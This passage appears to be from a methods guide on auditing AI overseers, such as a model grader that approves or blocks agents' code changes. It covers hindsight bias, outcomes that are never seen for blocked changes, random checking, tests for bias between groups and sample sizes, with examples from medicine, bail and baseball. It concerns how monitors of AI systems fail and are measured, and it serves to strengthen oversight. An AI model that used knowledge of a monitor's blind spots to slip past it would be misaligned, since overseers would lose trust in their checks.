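This finding has stronger support than Fischhoff's. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a larger effect than the original study did. The effect appeared even among people who said outcomes should be ignored. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, found average ratings of 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death.

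Models can make related mistakes. In Nakayashiki's experiment, an agent had used the more reliable of two tools, and the tool had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from the failure, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson before choosing a tool for the next run. It chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note, although it could see both tools' success records. Six of the 11 models accounted for most of this effect. The experiment tested agents choosing tools, so it is only indirect evidence about graders that review other systems' decisions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a closer parallel, a known bias in which model judges overlook faulty reasoning because the final answer is correct.

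### Judging decisions fairly

A sound decision can end badly because the overseer must act on a probability. At the grader's approval threshold, there are about 5.4 sound changes for every faulty one, so a change there has roughly a 16% chance of being faulty. If the company has set the threshold correctly, the grader should approve a change with a 10% chance of a fault, and one in ten such approvals will let a faulty change through.

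The simplest protection is to judge many decisions together. Suppose the log contains 100 approved changes, each of which the grader gave a 10% chance of being faulty. About 10 should turn out faulty, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 16. If 25 do, the grader is underestimating the risk, which no single failure could have shown. This assumes that the changes fail independently, which would not hold if one faulty shared library broke many of them at once. Baron and Hershey likewise say that people can learn about the odds from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions, but not from the outcome of one decision whose odds they already know.

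When a company has to judge a single case, such as a serious crash, reviewers should ask whether the approval was reasonable given what the grader could see, which the log records. Without the log, reviewers can only guess what the grader knew, so a bad outcome is fair grounds for suspicion, as Baron and Hershey accept.

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome does not work very well. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending, the effect fell only from 10.8 points to 9.2. When Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision on what was known beforehand, the rate of the worse choice fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested model judges that could see an earlier score. Neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the score's influence, though the paper tested these remedies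 on only one combination of model and task.

Blinding is more reliable, because reviewers can't be swayed by something they don't know. The company should hide both the outcome and the grader's verdict. It should also mix changes that failed with changes that did not, or reviewers will infer from being asked that something went wrong. Deciding whether a change was faulty requires the later evidence, so the review needs two steps. Reviewers first rate the decision from the log and lock their rating. They then see what happened and say whether there was a fault.

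### A worked design from medicine

Chen, Jiang and colleagues' audit of clinical AI follows most of these rules. The researchers replayed 300 patient cases to AI systems one stage at a time. Of these, 96 came from a Chinese cardiology ward, 96 from an American hospital database and 108 from a set of teaching cases. At each stage, the system saw only the test results that would have been available by then. When a result's date was uncertain, the researchers released it on the latest plausible day, so that a wrong date would delay the result rather than reveal it too early. They never showed the systems the doctors' own conclusions.

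A model judge then rated every decision, once for whether it was medically defensible and once for how much harm it could foreseeably cause. Because the judge was unreliable on harm, the researchers sampled 300 complete cases, each with a known inclusion probability, and had three annotators score every decision in them. They used the median score. A senior physician settled wide disagreements and reviewed a random 10% of the other decisions to check that the referral rule was not missing important cases. The researchers had fixed their main measures before running any model on the hospital cases.

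In 55.2% of the Chinese hospital cases where a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, at least one earlier decision could have caused moderate or severe harm (95% interval 42.9–66.9%). The figure was 76.2% for the American cases and 39.6% for the teaching cases. An auditor who scored only the final diagnosis would have passed all of these cases. The diagnosis is a fairly strong outcome, but it doesn't measure whether the patient was safe along the way.

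An important weakness of the design is that the raters knew the patient's final diagnosis, although they did not know which system had made a decision and could not see later test results. Chen and colleagues gave them the diagnosis so that they would notice dangers the original doctors had missed. To limit hindsight bias, Chen and colleagues told the model judge not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it, and to accept any medically defensible alternative. Such instructions helped little in Fischhoff's experiments, so some of the 55.2% may be due to hindsight. A case can look much easier afterwards. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), language models that had to choose which evidence to request got 33.1% of diagnoses right after three requests, compared with 73.5% when given the same amount of evidence chosen in hindsight.

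A company that copied the design could measure how much knowing the final outcome changes reviewers' ratings. It would hide the outcome from a random half of the reviewers and compare the two groups' ratings.

### When the definition of truth changes

An overseer's performance can seem to change when only the standard used to judge it has changed. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) explains how this happened at a website that grades baseball umpires. Until 2025, the site measured each pitch at the front of home plate and penalised only near-certain errors, because there was no agreed definition of the exact strike zone. The league's challenge system then introduced one. The 2026 zone is 17 inches wide, runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, and is measured at the middle of the plate with no margin for error.

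Umpire Scorecards adopted the new zone and estimated the effect from past seasons. Without the margin for error, about 1.5 more calls in every 100 would count as mistakes, and the new zone would add about 0.5 more. An umpire who had been right on 93% of calls would be charged with over a quarter more errors for the same calls. The site left its older figures on the old scale, so readers cannot compare them directly with the new ones.

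Lee and colleagues avoided the break by measuring every season from 2015 to 2026 against the same fixed zone, with a separate term in their model for the difference between that zone and the official one. They found that umpires also changed in 2026, when the boundary they actually called moved towards the automated zone by more than expected from the earlier trend. But the new definition and the challenge system arrived together, so the data cannot show which caused the move.

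The company could make the same mistake by starting to count slow software as a fault. If that added 43 cases to the 216 it already saw, the grader would appear to miss 20% more faults. The company could check whether the grader's judgments had changed by having it re-judge an anchor set, a fixed set of cases with trusted answers. It should also score at least one past month under both definitions. To do that, it must have kept the original crash reports and performance measurements, because a log of only "faulty" or "clean" labels doesn't contain enough information to rescore the cases.

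## Measuring error and bias when some outcomes are never seen

When the model grader blocks a code change, the change never runs, so nobody sees whether it would have caused a fault. Outcomes are selective when the decision determines whether anyone can see them. A longer outcome window would reveal more of the slow faults in approved changes, but it wouldn't show whether blocked changes would have caused any.

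*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) described the same difficulty with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. Released defendants aren't a random sample, because judges pick the ones they consider safe and may rely on information that isn't in any record. An auditor therefore can't safely infer the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records.

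In the running example, the company can count 270 faulty changes among the 9,000 it approved. (From here on, we assume it has found every faulty change it approved or corrected its count for those it missed.) It can't calculate the catch rate or the false-alarm rate, because both depend on how many of the 1,000 blocked changes were faulty. The catch rate could be anywhere from 0%, if none were faulty, to 79% (1,000 / 1,270), if all were.

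Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) point out in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that unseen outcomes are a problem for regulators too. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and a developer that calculates accuracy only from observed outcomes may overstate it. A bail algorithm could look accurate even if most of the people it kept in jail would never have reoffended.

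### Verification bias

Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias. Doctors usually order a definitive procedure, such as a biopsy, for patients who test positive, but not for most of the others.

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. The test flags 80 of the sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Doctors verify all 170 patients with positive results but only a tenth of the 830 with negative results, so they find 80 sick patients in the first group and 2 in the second. Among verified patients, the test appears to catch 98% of the sick (80 of 82) instead of the true 80%, and its false-alarm rate appears to be 53% instead of 10%.

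In the correction Begg and Greenes published in 1983, the auditor calculates the disease rate separately for verified positives and verified negatives, then applies each rate to everyone with that result. Here, 2 of the 83 verified negatives are sick, so the auditor estimates 20 among all 830 negatives, which brings the catch rate back to 80 / 100.

Correcting for unseen outcomes can change an estimate a lot. Alonzo describes a study of a heart ultrasound test in 487 emergency patients with chest pain. Only 78 of them had the definitive procedure. It was done on 62.5% of patients who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. The test detected 74.1% of coronary artery disease cases among those 78 patients, but the corrected estimate was 24.0%.

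That 24.0% assumes that the 28 verified negatives, 15 of whom had the disease, are representative of all 407. If doctors chose those 28 because something about them was worrying, the other 379 were probably healthier and the true catch rate was higher. Without any assumption about the unverified patients, the data are consistent with a catch rate from about 10% to 83%.

In code review, the bias is in the opposite direction, because the company sees outcomes for approved changes but not for blocked ones. Suppose engineers check 100 of the blocked changes and find 33 faulty. An analyst who simply pooled these with the approved changes would calculate a catch rate of 33 / 303, or 11%, instead of the true 55%. The medical pattern applies when an overseer flags cases without stopping them and the unflagged cases are rarely checked, as when a monitor marks an agent's transcripts for investigation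 and investigators rarely open the others.

### Why appeals do not measure accuracy

Appeals are a misleading source of outcomes, even though somebody has already checked the decision. Baseball's first season of challenges is an example. According to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026), players challenged 10,557 ball and strike calls during the season, and the automated system overturned 5,686, or 54%.

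FanGraphs put umpires' accuracy at 92.83% in 2025, and the new strike zone would probably lower it by only about two points. The overturn rate is much higher than umpires' overall error rate because players choose which calls to challenge. Lee and colleagues explain that only the batter, pitcher or catcher can ask for a review. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one whenever the umpire turns out to be right, so players have good reason to save them for calls they believe are wrong.

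Lee and colleagues' data imply roughly 350,000 called pitches in a season, so players challenged about 3% of them. If umpires got 8% wrong, they made about 28,000 mistakes, and challenges corrected only about a fifth of those mistakes.

The overturn rate also depends on who chooses which calls to challenge. It was 59% for catchers, 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers. Among catchers, Philadelphia's J.T. Realmuto won 81% of his challenges and Milwaukee's William Contreras won 57%, but that difference is not good evidence that Contreras had more accurate umpires.

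The overturn rate also depends on what players lose if a challenge fails. In Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), which covers the season up to June, teams with both challenges left succeeded 60% of the time in the first inning and 36% in the ninth. An unused challenge is worth little by the ninth, so players probably challenge even when they are unsure the call was wrong. An auditor who treated the overturn rate as an error rate would conclude that umpires become much more accurate late in games, but Kim and King found that they were least accurate in the ninth inning of close games.

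Some of the most serious mistakes are never recorded. *Challenge or Pass?* describes a first inning in which Starling Marte of the Royals took a called third strike with two runners on base. Tracking data showed the pitch was outside the zone, but Marte didn't challenge, and the inning ended. In another first inning, with nobody on base, Nathaniel Lowe of the Reds successfully challenged the first pitch he saw.

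Researchers can still measure baseball umpires' true accuracy because cameras track every pitch, challenged or not. In tennis, the Hawk-Eye camera system likewise records where balls land, whatever the officials call. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) uses Hawk-Eye's records, which have a reported average error of 3.6 mm.

The company with the model grader has no equivalent record for its blocked changes. If it let developers appeal against blocks, the share of appeals they won would depend on which blocks they contested. Appeals are still worth having. In a 2024 league survey that *Inside Baseball* (2026) cites, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges and 8% wanted full automation. But appeals correct the mistakes that people notice, so the company needs a separate sample of blocked changes to find out how many were blocked by mistake.

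### Checking a random sample

The main remedy is to check some blocked changes chosen at random, with a known inclusion probability for each. The auditor then weights each checked case by the inverse of that probability:

estimated faults = sum of 1 / π over the checked cases that were faulty

π is the case's inclusion probability. A faulty change that had a 10% chance of selection counts as ten, because about nine others like it went unchecked. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

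If the company checks 100 of the 1,000 blocked changes and finds 33 faulty, it estimates that 33 / 0.1, or 330, of the blocked changes are faulty. The standard error of the 33% is √(0.33 × 0.67 / 100), or 4.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is 9.2 points or 92 changes, so it runs from about 238 to 422 faulty changes. The catch rate is then between 238 / 508 and 422 / 692, or about 47% and 61%, and d′ is between about 1.3 and 1.8. The range for the catch rate is still wide, but before the checks it was 0% to 79%.

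The probabilities can differ. Suppose the company is most interested in the 200 blocks that the grader found most suspicious, so it checks 30% of those and 5% of the other 800. It finds 39 faulty changes among the first 60 and 10 among the other 40. The weighted estimate is 39 / 0.3 + 10 / 0.05 = 130 + 200, which is 330 again. Without the weights, the estimate would be 490, because 49 of the 100 checked changes were faulty.

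Weighting works only if the changes are selected at random. If engineers skip the tedious changes or add ones that look interesting, the recorded probabilities are wrong and so is the estimate. Every blocked change also needs some chance of selection. If the company never checks blocked changes to its payment system, no weighting can make the other cases represent those changes.

Very small probabilities cause a different problem. Take the version of the example where 54 faults in approved changes do not surface within 90 days. If the company checked 1% of the 9,000 approved changes for these faults, it would find about half a fault on average. In a typical month it would find none and estimate zero, or find one and estimate 100. The method is right on average, but the company would need many months of checks before the average was useful.

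The most reliable check is to release the selected changes and see what happens, as a bank could by lending to a random few of the applicants it had refused. But releasing 100 blocked changes would put about 33 faults into the company's live software. For most of these changes, a blind review by engineers is more sensible, even though engineers make mistakes too.

### When nobody can release a blocked change

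Some blocked actions are too dangerous to try, such as a command that might delete a customer database. The company can still run the command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where it can do no damage.

A sandbox will miss faults that appear only under real use. To estimate how many, the company can run its approved changes through the same sandbox and compare the results with what happened later. If the sandbox reveals 189 of the 270 known faults, it detects 70%. If it finds faults in 231 of the 1,000 blocked changes, the estimated number of faulty changes is 231 / 0.7, or 330. This assumes that the sandbox raises no false alarms and that faults in blocked changes are as hard to find as faults in approved ones. Faults in blocked changes may be easier to find, since the grader caught them, in which case the true number is below 330.

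Expert opinion is a weaker fallback. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, where doctors' treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. The study scores predictions against real outcomes where these are certain and, for the other patients, separately against experts' guesses about what would have happened.

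#### Random assignment to different overseers

A company can compare two graders without checking any blocked changes. Suppose it randomly assigns 10,000 changes to its current grader and another 10,000 to a rival. The current grader blocks 1,000 changes and misses 270 faulty ones. The rival blocks 1,100 and misses 210. Random assignment gives each grader about the same number of faulty changes, so the rival caught about 60 more. It also blocked 100 more changes, so it raised about 40 more false alarms. The company now knows roughly how switching would affect catches and false alarms, but it still doesn't know either grader's catch rate.

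D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that Ben-Michael and colleagues proved this in general for randomised trials of two decision systems. They assume that a case's outcome depends on the decision and not on who made it, and that the decision in one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. In code review, the second assumption would fail if an agent learned from having one change blocked and wrote its next change differently.

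To calculate the catch rate itself, the company needs the total number of faults, which it can estimate by comparing overseers who differ in strictness. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) used the fact that New York City assigns bail judges to cases more or less at random. If a judge released everybody, the misconduct rate in that judge's cases would approximate the rate for all defendants. No judge is that lenient, so the researchers estimated the rate by extrapolating from actual judges.

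The company could try the same thing by running its grader at three thresholds, each on a random batch of 10,000 changes:

| Threshold | Approved | Faulty among approved |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 9,000 | 270 |
| Lenient | 9,581 | 395 |
| Very lenient | 9,833 | 491 |

A straight line through the last two rows reaches 555 faults when the grader approves all 10,000 changes, compared with the true number of 600. The line falls short because the changes that even a very lenient grader blocks are mostly faulty, so the curve steepens towards the end. With 555 as the total, the usual grader's catch rate would be 51% instead of 55%. That is close enough to be useful, but a different extrapolation would give a different answer, and the data can't show which is best.

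The lenient setting also lets through 125 extra faults per batch, so this method still involves releasing bad changes. The method suits human reviewers better, because they already differ in how strict they are and the company only has to assign their cases at random.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' own method, contraction, also uses these differences. It starts with the most lenient decision-maker, whose approvals give outcomes for the widest range of cases. The auditor has a rival system reject the riskiest of those approvals until its approval rate matches a stricter decision-maker's, then compares how often the system's approvals go wrong with how often the stricter decision-maker's do.

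#### Bounds

Sometimes a company can only test a rival grader on cases that the current grader has already decided. The company then knows the outcomes of the cases that the current grader approved, whether or not the rival would have approved them. It doesn't know what would have happened in the cases that the current grader blocked and the rival would have approved. D'Amour met this problem as a graduate student, when consulting for a small-loans company. It was easy to check the cases where the AI was stricter than the loan officers, but nobody knew whether the applicants that only the AI would have accepted would have repaid their loans.

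The uncertainty is often smaller than it looks. Suppose the rival would have blocked 150 of the changes the current grader approved, 60 of them faulty, and approved 200 of the changes it blocked. If k of those 200 were faulty, the rival makes 210 + k misses and 560 + k false alarms, or 770 + 2k errors in total. That total could be anywhere from 770 to 1,170, but the rival makes fewer errors than the current grader, which makes 940, if k is below 85. If a miss does 5.4 times the harm of a false alarm, k has to be below about 68 for the rival to do less harm.

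These bounds are most useful for showing the company which changes to review. To choose between the graders, engineers only need to sample the 200 changes on which they disagree, not the other 800 that both graders would have blocked. If the company has also run a randomised trial of two live systems, it can combine their outcomes to narrow the bounds further. D'Amour notes that this gives narrower bounds than Lakkaraju and colleagues' approach, which uses only the most lenient system.

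### Testing for bias between groups

An audit may also need to check whether a grader holds one group's code to a stricter standard than another's. Comparing approval rates doesn't work if one group writes worse code. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing how the approved cases turn out instead, which is known as the outcome test. If a bank approves Black applicants only when they are exceptionally safe, its Black borrowers should repay more often than its white borrowers. The test is popular partly because it needs outcomes only for approved cases, and those are the outcomes an auditor has.

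The outcome test can indicate bias where there is none. Suppose two groups of agents each submit 1,000 changes. In group A, half the changes have a 1% risk of a fault and half have a 10% risk. In group B, half have a 1% risk and half a 30% risk. The grader estimates every risk correctly and blocks any change with a risk above 20%, whichever group submitted it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
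| Approved | 1,000 | 500 |
| Faults among approved changes | 55 (5.5%) | 5 (1%) |
| Catch rate | 0 of 55 (0%) | 150 of 155 (97%) |
| False-alarm rate | 0 of 945 (0%) | 350 of 845 (41%) |

The grader applies one rule to both groups, but the outcome test would suggest that it is stricter with group B, because group B's approved changes have far fewer faults. A double standard would show in the changes closest to the approval line, but the test averages all approved changes. That average depends on how much risk each group has well below the line. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

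*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a more troubling example. Police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the searches of red drivers and 44% of the searches of blue drivers. These figures can't establish which group faces discrimination, although the lower success rate for red drivers suggests that officers need less suspicion to search them. Officers could be searching red drivers above a 30% risk and blue drivers above 35%. But the same figures could also result if officers searched blue drivers above a 25% risk, which would be discrimination against blue drivers. In this second case, blue drivers' risks are more spread out, which makes the guilty easier to recognise.

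*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that catch rates and false-alarm rates have the same weakness, and the table for groups A and B illustrates it. In the earlier comparison, agents built on the grader's own model and agents built on a different one had equal rates. If the rates had differed, the company would not have known, because of this weakness, whether the grader was biased or one group's faults were harder to spot.

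#### Designs that avoid the trap

The most direct solution is to compare only the cases near the decision threshold. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2017) applied Becker's idea this way in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*. If judges are unbiased, white and Black defendants whom they only just release should commit misconduct equally often. Judges don't record how close each decision was, but a case that a lenient judge would release and a strict one would detain must be fairly close. Random assignment of judges therefore makes the comparison possible.

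A double standard is easier to detect when the grader records a suspicion score. The company can take changes that scored just below the blocking line, along with randomly checked ones that scored just above it, and compare their fault rates between one group and the other. If about 16% of one group's changes near the line are faulty but only 8% of the other's, the grader is blocking the second group on weaker evidence. This comparison requires enough cases near the line, and groups A and B have none. The grader could block group A above 28% risk and group B above 12%, and every decision would be the same as under the single 20% rule. To detect that double standard, the company would have to give the grader new changes with risks between 12% and 28%.

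Another option is to combine the two simple tests. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, proved that a group faces a stricter standard if it has both a lower approval rate and better outcomes among those approved, provided that the group's share of cases moves steadily in one direction as risk rises. Under a single standard, a riskier group would normally have a lower approval rate and worse outcomes.

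Groups A and B break the condition. Group B makes up half of the changes at 1% risk, none at 10% and all at 30%. It has fewer approvals and fewer faults, so the combined test would wrongly find bias. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law students, bail and police stops, although they had to estimate the risks from incomplete outcomes. They applied the test to 2.8 million stops by California police and found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in searches. A company should check the condition before relying on the test, because changes from an agent that submits both trivial edits and sweeping rewrites could easily violate it.

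Simoiu and colleagues took a third approach, the threshold test, which uses a statistical model to jointly estimate each group's spread of risks and the threshold it faces. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the ordinary outcome test misleading in real data. But as their police example shows, different combinations of risks and thresholds can fit the same figures. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that the threshold test's result therefore depends partly on the assumptions built into the model. The threshold test is better used as a second check than as the main evidence.

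Randomly assigning changes to two graders, as in the basketball design, can also avoid the trap. But Gaebler and Goel note that a comparison like this can reveal only relative differences, so it would miss a bias that both graders share.

#### Which kind of bias to measure

All of these designs define bias as the overseer tolerating less risk from one group than from another. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used a broader definition for New York's bail judges. They counted it as bias when white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct were released at different rates, whatever the reason, and attributed two-thirds of the overall gap in release rates to bias in this sense.

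By that definition, the grader treats group B unfairly. It blocks 41% of group B's sound changes and none of group A's, although it applies the same 20% rule to both. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* disagrees, arguing that such gaps mostly reflect how risk is spread within each group and are a poor measure of the quality of the decisions. The choice of definition matters because the remedies differ. If the grader held the two groups to different standards, the remedy would be to change the threshold. Here, though, 30% of group B's riskier changes are faulty and the grader can't identify which ones, so the company would do better to require more tests for those changes, which would let the grader approve more of the sound ones.

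## How many cases an audit needs

Chance affects every rate in an audit. In the running example, 270 of the 9,000 changes that the grader approved in a month were faulty, a fault rate of 3%. Another month with the same grader and the same kind of code could easily produce 250 or 290. An audit therefore needs enough cases to distinguish a real difference from chance variation.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

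Statistical power is the chance that an audit will detect a real difference. Analysts usually aim for 80%, and they count a difference as detected if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an audit of a given size would detect with that power.

Suppose the company compares fault rates among approved changes from two groups of agents. With n changes per group and true fault rates of p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n). The observed difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true difference has to be larger than that, because the observed one will fall short of it about half the time. If the true difference is another 0.84 standard errors beyond the line, the observed one will cross the line 80% of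 the time. Setting the true difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

n per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, calculated before those two values are rounded. To tell a 3% fault rate from 4%, the company needs 7.85 × 0.0675 / 0.0001, or about 5,300 approved changes per group. To tell 3% from 5%, it needs 7.85 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500 per group.

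Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Detecting the disputed same-race effect among umpires, which is 0.27 percentage points on a base rate of 32%, would take about 470,000 pitches per group.

The company can also use the formula to calculate the minimum detectable effect for a given number of cases. With 9,000 approvals in each of two months, that effect is about 0.75 percentage points, so the company would usually notice a rise from 3% to 3.75% but could easily overlook a smaller one.

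An audit that is too small can miss a real difference or exaggerate it. If the true rates were 3% and 4%, the company would detect the difference only about 14% of the time with 500 changes per group. When it did, the observed difference would have to be at least 2.3 points, more than twice the true one. The other 86% of the time, someone might wrongly conclude that the groups are equally good. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI models editing code, avoids this mistake. It estimated the effect of a change in wording on one model at 27.6 points, but its minimum detectable effect for that comparison was 34.9 points, so it treats the estimated effect as neither shown nor ruled out.

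### What raises the number

#### Clustered cases

The formula assumes that cases are independent. Changes to the same project share libraries and tests, so they tend to be faulty together. Decisions by one reviewer resemble each other too, as do attacks that use the same method. If cases come in clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster, the company has to multiply its sample size by the design effect:

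design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The same correction reduced ten model graders to the equivalent of about 3.5 independent ones. With 20 changes per project and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the audit needs about 10,300 changes per group instead of 5,300.

Even a weak correlation within clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the clusters are large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect model judges, collected 8,387 bias scores on 63 items, or about 133 per item. Scores for the same item had a correlation of 0.066, so together the scores gave about as much information as 870 independent ones.

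Adding cases to the same clusters soon adds little. Suppose the company wants to know about human reviewers in general and has 1,000 decisions from each of ten reviewers, again with a correlation of 0.05. Those 10,000 decisions are worth about 196 independent ones. However many decisions the ten reviewers made, the figure would never pass 10 / 0.05, or 200. The code-editing study had the same limitation. Its power depended on the number of different tasks, so repeating its 36 tasks would not have raised it.

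#### Many comparisons

If the company tests each of 20 groups of agents against the average at the 5% level, and none of them really differs, it has about a 64% chance of at least one false finding (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the level becomes 0.25%, so an observed difference has to be 3.02 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and telling 3% from 4% takes about 10,100 changes per group.

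Holm's method gives the same protection and finds slightly more. It compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of findings that are false. That is reasonable for a first screening, where the company will investigate each finding anyway. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that applies either method to every comparison between models, including those an analyst might prefer not to report. Testing the same comparison every week also produces more false findings, unless the company uses an anytime-valid test.

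#### Errors in the outcomes

Mistakes about which changes were faulty usually make two groups look more alike. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an equation for a model judge's errors that also holds for missed and falsely reported faults. With s and f again standing for the share of real faults that surface and the share of sound changes wrongly counted as faulty, it implies:

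observed difference = (s − f) × true difference

With the earlier values, where 80% of faults surface and 1% of sound changes are falsely reported as faulty, true rates of 3% and 4% appear as 3.37% and 4.16%. The company then needs about 9,100 changes per group instead of 5,300. Without the false reports, it would need about 6,700. Dividing the observed difference by 0.79 restores its size but increases the standard error by the same factor, so the company still needs the extra cases.

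These increases multiply, so with clustered changes, 20 comparisons and imperfect outcomes, the company would need nearly 34,000 approved changes per group, or almost four months of approvals for each.

### Rare harms

For some harms, such as deleting a customer's data, the company may have no cases at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n independent changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

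(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3 / n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 approved changes with no deletions, the company can say only that the rate is probably below about 0.1%. At 9,000 approvals a month, a rate of 0.1% would still mean nine deletions a month.

Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean outcomes, or 33 months of approvals, and the company would probably have replaced the grader by then. A single deletion would raise the bound from 3 / n to about 4.7 / n. If the company would notice only 80% of deletions, it also has to divide the bound by 0.8, so the bound after 3,000 clean changes is 0.125%.

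### Judging one human rater

A few hundred resolved cases are enough to identify a disastrous reviewer, but too few to rank ordinary ones. Suppose a human reviewer has approved 300 changes whose outcomes are now known, and 9 were faulty. The observed fault rate is 3%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%. The catch rate is harder to measure because it depends only on the faulty cases. If engineers fully checked 300 changes that the reviewer had judged, about 18 would be faulty. If the reviewer had caught 10 of those, the catch rate would be 56%, with a 95% interval from about 34% to 75%.

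Audits of breast screening have the same problem. Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, calculated how many mammograms a doctor must read before an auditor can be 95% confident that the doctor meets a minimum standard. A doctor who detects cancer at a typical rate, 4.4 per 1,000 mammograms, must read 2,770 to show that the true rate is above the minimum of 2.4 per 1,000. Showing that the doctor doesn't call back too many patients takes only 120 mammograms, because callbacks are much more common than detected cancers, at about one patient in ten.

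American doctors in large samples read an average of 1,777 mammograms a year, so one year of data is usually too little for an audit. Burnside and colleagues followed four doctors for three years. Two of them had a year in which their detection rate fell below the minimum, but all four clearly met the standard when the researchers combined the three years. A manager who looked at one year at a time might have sent two adequate doctors for retraining. But combining years means including older cases, which are weaker evidence of a doctor's current skill.

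#### Partial pooling

Another way to get more from a few hundred cases is to use what the company knows about its other reviewers. If 40 reviewers all had a true fault rate of 3% and 300 cases each, the worst would typically show a rate of about 5% by bad luck. Partial pooling allows for this by moving each reviewer's rate towards the group average, and moving it further when the reviewer has fewer cases:

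estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × group average

w = τ² / (τ² + v)

τ² is the variance of the true rates across reviewers, and v is the variance due to chance in one reviewer's rate. Suppose true rates vary around 3% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and one reviewer has 18 faults in 300 approvals, or 6%. Chance has a standard deviation of about 0.98 points for 300 cases, so w is about 0.51 and the estimate is 4.5%. With the same 6% rate over 3,000 cases, w would be 0.91 and the estimate 5.7%. At 300 cases, pooling also reduces the standard error from about 1.0 point to 0.7.

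In practice, analysts estimate τ and the reviewers' rates together in a hierarchical model. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, shows how to do this for the severity of individual graders, with human and model graders as separate groups. It uses simulated data, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used partial pooling in a real trial. The trial compared how novices with a language model and novices with only the internet performed on five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted models with and without pooling across tasks, and chose a pooled one because it predicted left-out data best.

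Partial pooling makes a bad reviewer look better than they are until enough cases accumulate. It also assumes that nothing distinguishes the reviewers in advance. If some handle only the riskiest changes, the company should pool them separately.

### What lowers the number

#### Checking the informative cases more often

Engineers learn more from checking a case by hand when they are less sure whether it is faulty. Suppose the grader gave 1,000 of its 9,000 approved changes a fairly high suspicion score, and 15% of these are faulty, compared with 1.5% of the other 8,000. The most efficient way to divide the checks is in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's fault rate. The suspicious changes would then get 27% of the checks, although they are only 11% of the approvals. By weighting each checked change by the inverse of its probability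 of being selected, the company could estimate the overall fault rate as precisely as with a simple random sample, using about 25% fewer checks.

If the company cares more about total damage than the number of faults, it should also multiply by the damage a fault would cause. It would then check changes to the payment system more often than equally doubtful changes to an internal tool.

#### Comparing overseers on the same cases

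A company comparing two graders should give both of them the same changes. Suppose one grader catches 55% of faulty changes and the other 60%. On separate sets of changes, telling them apart takes about 1,530 faulty changes for each grader. On the same changes, only the ones where the graders disagree affect the comparison. If d is the share of faulty changes on which they disagree, and δ is the difference in catch rates:

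n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

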